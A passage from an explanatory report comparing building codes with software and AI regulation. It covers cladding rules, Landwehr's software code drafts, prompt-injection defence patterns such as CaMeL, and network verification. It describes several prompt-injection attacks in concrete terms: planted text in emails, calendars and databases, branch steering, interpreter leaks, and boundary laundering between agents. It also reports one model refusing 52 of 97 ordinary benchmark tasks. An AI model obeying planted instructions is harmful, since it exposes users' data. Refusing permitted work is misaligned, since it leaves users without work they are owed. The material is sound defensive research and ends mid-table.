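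For these buildings, the ban removed the full-scale test and the assessment as alternatives to using the listed materials. The MHCLG memorandum says the ban would "leave no room for doubt" about which materials were suitable, and estimates the cost to the organisations affected at £24.9 million to £33.7 million a year. The listed solution already required limited combustibility, and a clear version of that rule, properly enforced, would have kept the panels off the tower, so the ban does not show that the performance route alone had failed.

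Even the ban needed a list of exemptions, which MHCLG expected to review more often than the usual once every five years because building technology changes. Repairing existing buildings has taken much longer than changing the rule. By the end of 2025, work had started on 2,168 buildings with unsafe cladding or similar defects and finished on 1,475 of them.

Since then, England has moved in both directions at once. In a consultation that ran from March to July 2026, the Building Safety Regulator proposed removing deemed-to-satisfy provisions from the guidance on cavities inside walls, because it wants the guidance to state required performance rather than name products. It also proposed a height above which designers of buildings with combustible structures could no longer rely on Approved Document B. The document's fire ratings assume a frame of masonry, concrete or steel, which, unlike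 a timber frame, adds no fuel to a fire. Nobody had needed to state a height limit while few tall buildings were made of wood.

### When rules about results work

*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a workshop where American regulators and researchers compared their experience in fields from railways to nuclear power. Many participants agreed that performance rules work well when someone can measure and verify the actual result. For example, a monitor in a smokestack can record emissions continuously, so a regulator can set a limit and let the factory decide how to meet it.

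Regulators usually have nothing to measure for rare disasters until it is too late, so they have to rely on predictions. Fire models need assumptions about how people will react to an alarm, and no model can cover every possible fire. One participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company chooses and interprets its data so that its own design looks safe. Few outsiders can check a complex model, and a regulator who can't may have to accept the company's analysis or hire a consultant. Tests of the cladding used at Grenfell were manipulated, which is worse than self-delusion, but the manipulation exploited the same dependence on evidence from the seller.

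The precision of a performance rule also matters. A rule could require a railway to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, or to keep them at least three feet from the track. Both are performance rules because neither specifies how to cut the plants, but an inspector can check the second with a tape measure. England's requirement that walls "adequately" resist fire was imprecise, like the first, which made the unclear guidance on how to meet it more dangerous.

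Measuring results works better for some properties of a building than for others. WBDG describes outcome-based codes, which set a target for something easily measurable and check it after people move in. Energy use is a good candidate because a meter records it and an owner who misses the target can make improvements. Leaks are harder to check because they may stay hidden for years. Resistance to a severe fire or earthquake is harder still because most buildings never face one.

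Measurement is not enough if nobody has to answer for the result. The Babylonian code of Hammurabi, which Taft calls the first known building code, was performance-based: if a house fell and killed its owner, the builder was put to death. A penalty after the event can make builders careful, but only if they expect to be around to face it, and in New Zealand many had closed their companies by the time the walls rotted. The same could happen with a small AI company that sells a system and folds before anyone finds the fault. (This is an inference, as is the comparison with AI at the end of this section.)

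Prescriptive rules can also hide ignorance. Some workshop participants called them a "fig leaf" because a building can follow them without anyone knowing how safe it is. This was true of the steel joint and is still true of the ordinary wall stud. Asking what a rule is meant to achieve can expose such gaps, even if the regulator keeps the rule.

The evidence doesn't settle whether performance-based or prescriptive rules are better overall. Several participants thought performance rules preferable in the vast majority of cases, but Coglianese and colleagues searched the literature, asked experts around the world, and found no systematic study comparing the results of the two approaches. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warns against treating performance rules as a panacea and urges regulators to consider how they would enforce each option.

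Most countries keep both prescriptive and performance-based rules because each covers a weakness in the other. Officials can't use a list of approved designs to judge a design that isn't on it, but a performance requirement gives them some basis for doing so. If a code had only performance requirements, every builder would have to prove that every wall meets them. Coglianese and colleagues report that small firms may prefer to be told exactly what to do, since finding their own solution costs money. They also suggest that prescriptive rules may be the better choice where the risk is high and existing technology is known to work.

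Prescriptive and performance-based rules can apply to the same object. American passenger trains must have cars with parts that crumple to absorb the impact of a crash, and a separate rule sets how much of the impact those parts must absorb.

A builder's choice of route depends largely on the size of the project. Taft observes that on a large, complex building, proving an unusual design takes a smaller share of the budget and brings greater benefits. A company making an ordinary email assistant would probably prefer a listed design, while one developing a new kind of agent for thousands of customers could better afford to prove its design safe.

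## What happened when software engineers wrote building codes for software?

Software engineers have tried to write prescriptive codes for software. The idea came largely from Carl Landwehr, who led computer security research at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory for 23 years. He argued in *A Building Code for Building Code* (2013) that forty years of research had taught engineers how to build software with relatively few security flaws, but not how to get those lessons into practice.

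When the Federal Trade Commission sued the hotel group Wyndham over lax data security, Wyndham argued in court that the agency had never told companies which practices to adopt. Landwehr (2013), in *Metaphorical Cybersecurity and Building Codes*, took this as a hint that even industry might be interested in a building code for software.

### Flaws that a code could rule out

The proposal depends on the claim that the overwhelming majority of the security flaws attackers exploit are implementation errors, which programmers make while turning a design into working code. According to a National Academies report that Landwehr quotes, this makes security a partial exception, because most problems with dependable software start with mistakes about what the software should do.

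The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic, is an example. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message, state its length, and ask for it back, but it did not check the stated length. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next in the other computer's memory, which might include passwords. The flaw went unnoticed for more than two years, although programmers had known about this type of mistake for decades.

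A code could require evidence that software is free of such well-known types of flaw, without requiring proof that it is secure in general. In *We Need a Building Code For Building Code*, Landwehr (2015) argues that experts from research and industry should agree on the rules first, perhaps with support from insurers, and that governments can adopt them later. Landwehr considered it "wishful thinking" to wait for a law, because the software industry had fought off most regulation.

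Inspection also has to be simple. Earlier government schemes mostly checked whether security functions were well designed, but many attacks exploited ordinary code elsewhere in the product. By 2015, automated tools could search all of the code for some types of flaw. Landwehr wanted to leave out any rule that required intensive expert review to check, because there would never be enough qualified reviewers.

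Landwehr admits that architects and builders don't love their codes, which are long, sometimes require outdated technology and make people wait for inspections. A software code could have the same faults. A discussion group that considered the idea in 2012 also worried that software is more complex than buildings and changes faster.

### Forty people and 35 proposals

In November 2014, forty people met in New Orleans to draft a code for the software in medical devices. They came from device makers, software companies, universities and government, including the Food and Drug Administration. *Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda* (Landwehr, 2015) describes how they chose the code's rules, which they called elements.

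Participants and others had proposed 35 elements in advance. Five small groups discussed them, and that evening the organisers and group leaders reduced the list to 18, partly by merging related proposals. The next morning each group picked its top ten. All but one of the elements made at least one group's list, so the organisers kept all 18. Nine other proposals went onto a research agenda because they seemed promising but not ready.

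The draft gives four pieces of information about each element:

- what it means and what it is for
- which vulnerabilities it reduces
- what the developer needs in order to comply
- what an outside evaluator needs in order to check

The last item lets people see how much work inspection would take before they adopt the rule. The draft's element on software testing shows why this is useful. Suppose a pump may deliver a drug only if its door is closed, the dose is within limits and the line is clear. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but the rule requires only four tests: one where all three conditions hold, and three where exactly one fails. In general, k conditions require at least k + 1 tests, so 20 conditions require at least 21 tests instead of about a million. The evaluator then reviews the specification and the test results. Even so, the draft warns that the rule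 may be impractical for large programs.

Some participants had a commercial interest in the result, as happens on the committees that write house codes. A representative of Arxan Technologies, which sold anti-tampering software, presented several items on that subject, and the draft includes an anti-tampering element. AdaCore, which sells tools for the programming languages Ada and SPARK, also took part, and its *A Building Code for Building Code* (2015) later described the two languages as ideally suited to six of the elements. The draft didn't require anyone to buy from either company, and many free languages met its strictest language rule.

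### Choosing a safer language

That language rule is the draft's closest equivalent to a span table. A program written in C or C++ can try to read the 70th item in a list of 64, and the computer may return whatever is stored past the end of the list. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Python and Rust are designed to prevent this, either by rejecting the code before it runs or by checking each read while it runs. The language's designers do this work once, and everyone who programs in the language benefits.

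Landwehr compares using C to constructing a building from flammable materials. The draft still allows it, but offers three fallback options, which get weaker further down the table:

| Element | What the developer does | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe language | Writes the program in a language that prevents memory errors | Recompiles the source code to confirm that it produces the delivered program |
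| Language subset | Uses only the safer features of a language such as C | Scans the source code for forbidden features |
| Automated protection | Uses tools that add memory checks to the program | Reruns the tools or scans the finished program |
| Coding standard | Follows rules for using the full language safely | Runs an automated checker and reviews the rest by hand |

An evaluator can check the first element without understanding what the program does. But a memory-safe program can still give a patient the wrong dose. Rust also lets programmers mark sections where the compiler can't guarantee memory safety, so an evaluator would have to look for those.

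Stopping a memory error can cause other problems, because a medical device can't shut down every time a check fails. When protection is automated, the draft tells developers to decide in advance how the device should respond, for example by resetting itself and recording the error.

### Bricks without an architecture

In his 2013 talk, Landwehr suggested that a code should cover a system's security architecture as well as its programming language. The medical draft mostly dropped architecture. Its stated aim was to specify the properties of the bricks, "not to specify the architecture of the structure". The participants still thought architecture mattered, but they focused on the bricks because most exploited flaws were there and few other standards efforts covered them.

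The separation isn't complete. Under one element, designers give each program only the privileges it needs, and under another, they check every input before using it. But nobody proposed any elements for keeping a device working safely during an attack or restoring it afterwards. The draft therefore has little that corresponds to the robustness rules that followed Ronan Point, which limit the damage when one part of a building fails.

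The draft also leaves out evidence that its elements work, although the workshop organizers had listed effectiveness as the first criterion in their invitation and asked for specific evidence. Landwehr explains that codes for physical buildings don't usually include such evidence, and that the evidence people had submitted varied widely and didn't always match how much support an element had.

The second reason is a warning sign, because engineers also agreed about the welded steel joint before Northridge. The warning matters less for memory-safe languages, whose design explains why certain errors can't occur. A coding standard has no such explanation, so only a record of results can show how many flaws it prevents. The organisers still thought that elements should have strong evidence before entering a code.

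### The power-system draft

Participants in a second workshop, at the University of Illinois in November 2016, drafted a building code for the software that runs electric power systems. The draft, described in *Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda* (Landwehr and Valdes, 2017), covers the structure of a system as well as its individual pieces. It requires developers to specify how critical information may flow through the system, enforce those limits, and isolate critical components from the rest so that an attacker who takes over one part can't easily reach the others.

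Some of these additions are harder to inspect. The draft requires a secure development process but lets the vendor choose the process, so an evaluator has to judge whether the vendor followed it. Another proposal, for "layered, traceable assurance and verification", was too vague to check, so the participants replaced it with a software bill of materials, a list of every component in the product and where it came from. A bill of materials doesn't prevent flaws, but when someone discovers a flaw in a component, the owner can use the list to check whether the product contains that component.

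The power-system draft restored references for each element, though not all of them are evidence. The entry on memory-safe languages cites results from a programming contest in which teams built software and then attacked each other's, while the entry on stress testing cites a textbook.

### What became of the drafts

IEEE published the medical code in 2015 (24x7, 2015). The group that wrote it had no plans to maintain it and offered it to any standards body that wanted it. Two years later, Landwehr and Valdes wrote that it was still a stimulus to people developing medical security standards, but they named no standard that had adopted it. Neither draft appears to have become law anywhere.

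Some of the same rules later appeared in official US guidance. *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, calls it dangerous to develop new products for critical infrastructure in C or C++ where a memory-safe language is readily available. It asked makers of existing products to publish a plan by the end of 2025 for removing memory errors from their most important code. It also recommends a software bill of materials. For the memory rule, it cites only other government documents, so the similarity doesn't show that Landwehr's drafts influenced it.

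The guidance is voluntary, and it lists what to avoid rather than what to build. A developer who avoids every listed bad practice has no assurance of having complied with the law, unlike a builder who follows the house code. The agencies warn that leaving a practice off the list does not mean they approve of it. Even so, in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, Livesay (2025) calls the guide controversial and reports that some people saw it as a possible first step towards making software companies liable for flaws.

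In June 2025, CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* described memory-safe languages as the most comprehensive protection against memory errors. In the full guidance, CISA and the National Security Agency concede that other languages are still necessary in places. ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* gives older systems and other companies' code libraries as examples. New software often contains old software, which makes it different from a new house.

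The European Union has gone further by passing a binding law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024. It requires products with digital elements to have a level of security appropriate to their risks and to go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It also requires manufacturers to list components in a bill of materials, as the power-system draft does. The Act is mainly performance-based and has no equivalent of the draft's rule on programming languages. As adopted, it applies most of these duties from December 2027.

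American efforts have continued partly outside government. Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who had helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign CISA's pledge to build safer products, started their own software safety organisation in November 2026, according to *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That July, the Center for Internet Security and the industry group SAFECode had updated their guide to assessing software security practices, adding more material on AI (CIS, 2026). Thirteen years after Landwehr's essay, parts of the idea are widespread, but software still has no equivalent of the residential code, with maintained rules, local inspectors and legal approval for whoever follows the rules.

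### What an AI code could borrow

Neither workshop draft discusses AI, so what follows is inference. Much of an AI product is ordinary software, and many of the elements would apply directly to that part. An assessor could check that the product has only the privileges it needs, runs only approved programs and records what it does. Digital signatures would help detect models that change after approval. The developer would sign the file of weights, and anyone could later confirm that the product still used the file the assessor had tested, although this would not show that the model was safe.

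For the model itself, Landwehr's method requires a known type of flaw and an easy way to check that it is absent. Comparing prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection, shows the difficulty most clearly. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can type a command of their own, and the database may run it. CISA and the FBI recommend sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as data. An inspector can search the source code for places where the programmer failed to do this.

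A language model normally receives its instructions and the material it is reading as one sequence of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to ignore commands in the material, but nothing in an ordinary model guarantees that it will. Some agent designs therefore use software outside the model to keep the instructions separate from the material.

The other checks don't work on learned weights either. Recompiling a program shows which language the programmer used, but reproducing a model from its training recipe would show only where its weights came from. The pump's software has three written conditions to test, but a model has billions of numbers and no list of the conditions it acts on. Testers can find inputs that make the model fail, but they can rarely rule out a whole type of failure.

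Landwehr started with the bricks because programmers' mistakes caused most successful attacks. That reason is also weaker for AI. Prompt injection can succeed even when programmers implement the design correctly, so an AI code would need rules about architecture from the start. The closest model is the power-system draft's rule on information flows, which limits how far the damage from a flaw can spread rather than removing the flaw. To check that a system follows this rule, an evaluator has to understand both the system and the developer's plan for it, which brings back the bottleneck Landwehr wanted to avoid. AI models could do some of that reviewing, but a regulator would need a reason to trust them. A list of standard architectures could also reduce the work, because experts would only have to analyse each architecture's information flows once.

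## Which AI agent designs have security properties known in advance?

Security researchers have analysed how information flows through some AI agents, and a few designs have security properties that hold whichever model the developer uses. These designs are the closest thing AI has to a span table, but they address only one hazard, prompt injection.

### Designing for a model that will be fooled

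An assistant asked to summarise a user's email may read a message containing an instruction addressed to the assistant. If the model follows that instruction, and the assistant can search files and send mail, the sender can do both through the assistant.

Training the model to ignore such sentences and filtering them out beforehand both help, but *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that these measures make attacks harder without ruling any out. More than a decade of research has not solved a comparable problem in image recognition, where an attacker alters a picture to make a model misread it.

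Their alternative is to assume that the attack on the model will succeed and to limit what the attacker gains. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must be safe too, since a link in a summary can send private data to whoever runs the linked website.

An agent built this way cannot attempt every task a user might request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. A list of approved designs would therefore cover agents built for particular jobs.

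### Six patterns

The paper describes six patterns that follow this principle:

| Pattern | What the agent may do | What hostile text cannot do | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Translate a request into one of a fixed set of actions, without seeing the results | Reach the model through a result | The choice among the listed actions, if the request itself is hostile |
| Plan-then-execute | Fix a list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted, then carry it out | Add a tool call | The content that goes into the planned calls |
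| Map-reduce | Have a separate copy of the model read each document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no, then combine the answers | Affect how the agent reads other documents | The answer about the hostile document itself |
| Dual model | Let a planning model with tools direct a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools | Give instructions to the model that has the tools | Whatever the quarantined model returns |
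| Code-then-execute | Write a program before reading anything untrusted, then have ordinary software run it | Add steps to the program | The values the program handles, and which of its branches runs |
| Context minimisation | Turn the user's request into something like a database query, then delete the request before the model writes its answer | Influence the wording of the answer directly | The query itself |

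The paper's main example is a user who tells an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". Before opening the calendar, a plan-then-execute agent commits to two tool calls, one that reads today's calendar and one that emails John at his company address. An outsider may have planted text in a meeting invitation, but that text cannot make the agent email anyone else or delete a file, because neither action is in the plan. However, the plan leaves the body of the email blank, and the agent fills it in after reading the calendar, so the outsider can change what John reads. John might get a false schedule, or a request to approve a payment that seems to come from his employee.

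Writing the plan as a program doesn't fix this. The program reads the calendar, has a model format the result, and emails it to John. The planted text can still alter the formatted result.

Map-reduce limits the damage further when the job can be divided. If a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department, a separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could write a file that tricks the model into counting it as an invoice, but a forged invoice would have the same effect.

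Restricting an AI agent to a few tools does not necessarily make it safe. An assistant that has committed to using only "find" and "move" could still move a private file into a public folder. The action-selector pattern avoids this by fixing whole actions in advance, but the model then does little more than work out which action the user wants.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten products and recommend combining them, since any single pattern is unlikely to be enough. The patterns make some products much less useful. For example, their safest design for a programming assistant lets it see other people's code only as a strictly formatted description of functions, without explanations or examples.

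The paper reports no experiments. It argues for each pattern by working out which text can reach which component, so the patterns resemble pre-calculated provisions more than rules that rest on a record of good service. (Comparisons with building codes in this section are inferences.)

Researchers have tested a simpler rule, which is to give an agent only the tools its task needs. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) enforced this rule through an operating-system kernel, outside the model's control. In tests with a small OpenAI model, attacks succeeded in 48% of runs when the agent could use every tool and in 7% when it had only the necessary ones. An inspector could check compliance by reading the list of tools an agent is allowed to use, but a 7% success rate for attacks is still high.

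### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

The code-then-execute pattern has a working implementation in CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its four parts:

- A planning model sees the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of the language Python. It never sees untrusted text.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns pieces of information, such as a name or a date. It has no tools.
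- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It labels every value with where the value came from and who may read it.
- Policies are short functions that the interpreter runs before each tool call. Each one looks at the labels and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a company chat channel and tell him the meeting is at three. The interpreter fetches the messages and labels them as coming from the channel, where other people can write. The quarantined model picks out an address, which inherits the label. When the program tries to send the message, the interpreter blocks the call because a policy requires recipients to come from a trusted source.

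A plan-then-execute agent would have sent the message because sending was in the plan, and anyone who had posted a false address for Bob would have received it. But CaMeL with this policy also refuses when the address is correct, because the labels record where an address came from, not whether it is Bob's.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe a costlier attack. A user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and an attacker plants text elsewhere that gives a different account for the same payment. The tool and the amount both match the request, so only the origin of the account number reveals the attack. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) shows that a rule about destinations can also miss an attack, because it can approve a message that contains a secret if the recipient is permitted. CaMeL's labels, which record who may read each value, are meant to catch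 such cases.

CaMeL checks each tool call as it comes up, much as an inspector visits a house during construction. It may refuse the last step of a long job after the agent has already spent time and money on the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues add something closer to plan review. Their software converts the program into a diagram of every state it can reach, then searches all the paths for a violation before anything runs. They write the rule about recipients as:

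AG(send message ⇒ recipient trusted)

"AG" means "on every path, at every step". The method could check 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for a standard set of tests this way. Most of the others depend on facts available only while the program runs, such as who currently has access to a shared file. The method can also enforce an order of events, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network.

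### What the protection costs

AgentDojo is a set of tests that simulates office work, team chat, banking and travel booking. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals that an attacker might pursue by planting text for the agent to read. Researchers measure how many tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Kairos* (2026) cites a report that CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as an ordinary agent. Li and colleagues timed a subset of their runs and found a runtime overhead of 12.95 times for CaMeL and 1.63 times for their own design.

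Strict policies can reduce task completion by much more than seven percentage points. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but each model completed only 18 of 48 attempts at the ordinary tasks, about half as many as with the policies off. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on all 97 tasks with a small Anthropic model and no attacks, and it completed 49. These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't contradict the 77%, but a buyer shouldn't count on that figure.

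Garby and colleagues also estimate how much of the protection comes from planning in advance and how much from the policies. In 97 of the 144 banking combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the program for that task would never call. Planning in advance generally stops these attacks without labels. In the other 47, the program already contains the calls the attacker needs, so the defence depends on checking values.

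They found one surprising exception, in a task that required reading a file and following its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The program was fixed in advance, as the pattern requires, but when the policies were off, an attacker who controlled the file could use any tool. A code entry would need to forbid programs like this one.

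Garby and colleagues built an agent whose programs can explicitly mark an untrusted value as acceptable. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the contents of the file. Rules about data flow can't distinguish this attack from the task the user requested, so they can stop it only by blocking the task.

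### Errors in the interpreter

CaMeL's guarantee depends on the software that tracks the labels, and Garby and colleagues found two leaks. First, a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, so a variable that stays the same because of a secret keeps its "public" label. Second, the software around the interpreter retries after a refusal. Each attempt reveals a little information through whether a policy refused it, and enough retries can reveal a whole secret.

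Their alternative is a small programming language with computer-checked proofs. The main theorem is roughly that changing data an observer isn't entitled to see cannot change the odds of anything the observer does see, except by stopping the program from finishing. The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running, except for values that a program explicitly accepts. Developers still have to label the sources correctly and put checks on the right tools.

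A regulator could require proofs of this kind for any interpreter on its list. Anyone with the proof files can have a computer recheck them, whereas the builder who relied on the misprinted joist span had no practical way to notice the mistake.

### Where the design stops working

CaMeL's policies work best when each tool has a clear meaning, as "send email" does. An agent that operates a computer through its screen has tools like "click here", which might log in, delete a file or open a hostile website, depending on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The planning model's program had to cover what might appear on the screen, so the average program contained 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models and processed 1.88 times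 as much text as an undefended agent.

Attackers could not add actions to these programs, but they could disguise part of a web page so that the agent took a branch they preferred. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried two defences that cross-checked what the agent saw, and attacks got past both. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes fixing the permitted websites and tools for each branch in advance, and asking the user for security-critical values that no authorised source can supply.

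*INFUSE* (2026) reports an even weaker result for agents that run commands directly on an operating system. A "CaMeL-style" control produced no clear reduction in successful attacks across five models. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptation, so it is not evidence against CaMeL itself. But it does show why an entry would need scope limits like those in a span table. Without them, a developer could cite results from well-defined email tools to justify an agent that can run any command.

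### Secure agents in an insecure system

An email summariser and a payment tool can be unsafe to connect even if each was approved separately. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this kind of failure with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinating agent passed jobs to one agent that read a database and another that sent messages.

The user asked the system to send a colleague named Julie a summary of job applicants, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents correctly handled the planted text as data. But the coordinator then put the summary, including the planted text, in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the coordinator as its trusted user. The messaging agent therefore read the planted text as part of an instruction and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

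Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and they prove that it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents in which some tool returns untrusted text. The agent with that tool has either a subordinate or a superior. If it has a subordinate, a user can make a request that leads it to read the text and include it in an instruction to the subordinate. If it has a superior, the superior can receive the text and include it in its next instruction to the same agent. The proof assumes only that users can ask for these ordinary sequences of steps.

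Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of it. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot see. The researchers tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked runs per model in each arrangement:

| Model | Successful attacks: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
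|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The task figures come from runs without attacks. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its task figures cover the other 45.

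Every attack that succeeded against separately protected agents used boundary laundering. The two strongest models lost the least usefulness, which suggests that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning. But the researchers ran CaMeL without policies, so these losses come mostly from planning in advance, and policies could add to them. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Some tasks, for example, turned out later to need an extra step.

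In the GPT-5.5 row, the model resisted every attack without help, and CaMeL only made it less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the zero as immunity, because larger contests in which people adapt their attacks have beaten every leading model tested. Unlike a test score, CaMeL's guarantee about actions also covers attacks that nobody has tried or thought of yet, provided the interpreter works. Whether that guarantee is worth losing a fifth of an agent's usefulness depends on what the agent can do if it fails.

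### An illustrative code entry

The entry below illustrates what a listing for an email assistant might look like. No regulator has proposed it. Its provisions are inferences from the studies above, and the reasons serve as commentary, like that accompanying some building codes.

| Part | Provision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | The assistant searches and summarises one person's mailbox and drafts replies for that person to send. | A narrow job can be planned before the assistant reads any email. |
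| Required component | A planning model receives the user's typed request and the list of tools, but no email. | Planted text cannot add steps. |
| Required component | A quarantined model with no tools reads the email. | A model that has been fooled cannot act. |
| Required component | An approved interpreter labels every value and checks policies on recipients and content before each tool call. | A planned step can still carry a harmful value. |
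| Required component | Separate software shows the user the recipient and full text, removes invisible characters, and waits for the user to press "send". | Invisible characters can carry data past a careful reader. |
| Scope limit | The only tools are search, read and save draft. | Each extra tool gives a false value more ways to do harm. |
| Scope limit | A reply may draw only on the conversation it answers and on messages the user selects. | A sender could otherwise obtain other people's mail. |
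| Scope limit | Summaries appear as plain text, without working links or images that load. | Links and images can send data to outsiders. |
| Scope limit | Text from email may not enter an instruction to another agent or a later planning request. | This prevents boundary laundering. |
| Inspection | Compare the permissions on the mail account with the list of tools. | The mail server should refuse anything else. |
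| Inspection | Trace every input to the planning model through the source code. | One missed route defeats the design. |
| Inspection | Put harmless marked text in test emails, and confirm that it never reaches the planning model and that the policies refuse forbidden drafts. | This catches faults in how the developer built the product. |
| Inspection | Check the interpreter's digital signature, and inspect again if the tools, policies or interpreter change. | The approval covers one version of these parts. |

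The limit on what a reply may use would be unpopular. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to handle requests such as answering a message with whatever information the sender wants, taken from the user's recent mail. A hostile sender could use that request to try to extract secrets. Under this entry, the user would first have to select the messages the assistant may draw on, which is less convenient.

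The "send" button is a weak safeguard by itself. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, and people who approve drafts all day will eventually stop reading them. The other components limit the damage when that happens.

Tracing the planning model's inputs is much harder than reading a grade stamp. If many developers shared an approved interpreter, the assessor would only have to check how the product connects to it.

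The entry doesn't name a model or require new tests when the developer switches models. It assumes that the quarantined model will be fooled, so security doesn't depend on a measured value that might have to be lowered, as Southern Pine's strength value was. The product's usefulness does depend on the model, but customers can judge usefulness more easily than security. Under multi-CaMeL, the share of tasks completed ranged from 7.2% to 84.4% across models.

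### What the certificate would leave out

A certificate under this entry would cover where data can go and which actions the assistant can take, but not whether its answers are true or sensible. John Doe's schedule could pass every required check and reach the right person but still be wrong, because someone planted text in the calendar or the model made a mistake.

The same gap appears in products that take no dangerous actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a tool for screening job applications that reads each résumé separately. This prevents applicants from planting text that lowers a rival's score, but they can still plant text that raises their own.

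The planning model can also misjudge what the user wants. In the attack-free test by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 of the 97 tasks failed under both CaMeL and their extension because the program, though permitted, did not do what the user had asked. This kind of mistake wastes a draft in an email assistant, but it could lead a medical assistant to give a patient dangerous advice without breaking any rule about data.

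## Can an AI model itself be analysed once and approved for general use?

The illustrative entry for an email assistant, like CaMeL, puts its guarantee in the software around the model. A regulator could offer developers much more by approving the model itself. For some small networks with one narrow job, researchers can already prove what the network will do. (Remarks about how a regulator might use this work are inferences, as before.)

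### Proving what a small network does

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers first stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the lowest score marks the best one.

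Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distance and speed vary continuously, so there are always untested values between the tested ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved statements about every input in a given range.

The method relies on the simple arithmetic inside these networks. Each node adds up its weighted inputs. If the total is positive, the node is on and outputs the total; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. For any fixed set of on nodes, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input meets a set of linear conditions.

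A toy network with one input, x, and two nodes shows how this works:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

output = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the claim is that the output never exceeds 2 when x is between −1 and 2. The verifier looks for a counterexample in each combination of on and off:

- If only h₁ is on, x is positive and the output equals x, which is at most 2.
- If only h₂ is on, x is negative and so is the output.
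- If both are off, x is 0 and so is the output.
- Both can't be on, because x would have to be positive and negative at once.

There is no counterexample, so the claim holds for all of the infinitely many values in the range.

With two possible states per node, n nodes have 2ⁿ combinations. An ACAS Xu network has 300 nodes and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex skips most of them by calculating limits on each node's value. Fixing about a tenth of the nodes was often enough for those limits to determine the rest. But Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the computing time of every known method grows steeply with the number of nodes.

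These are some of the claims they checked:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
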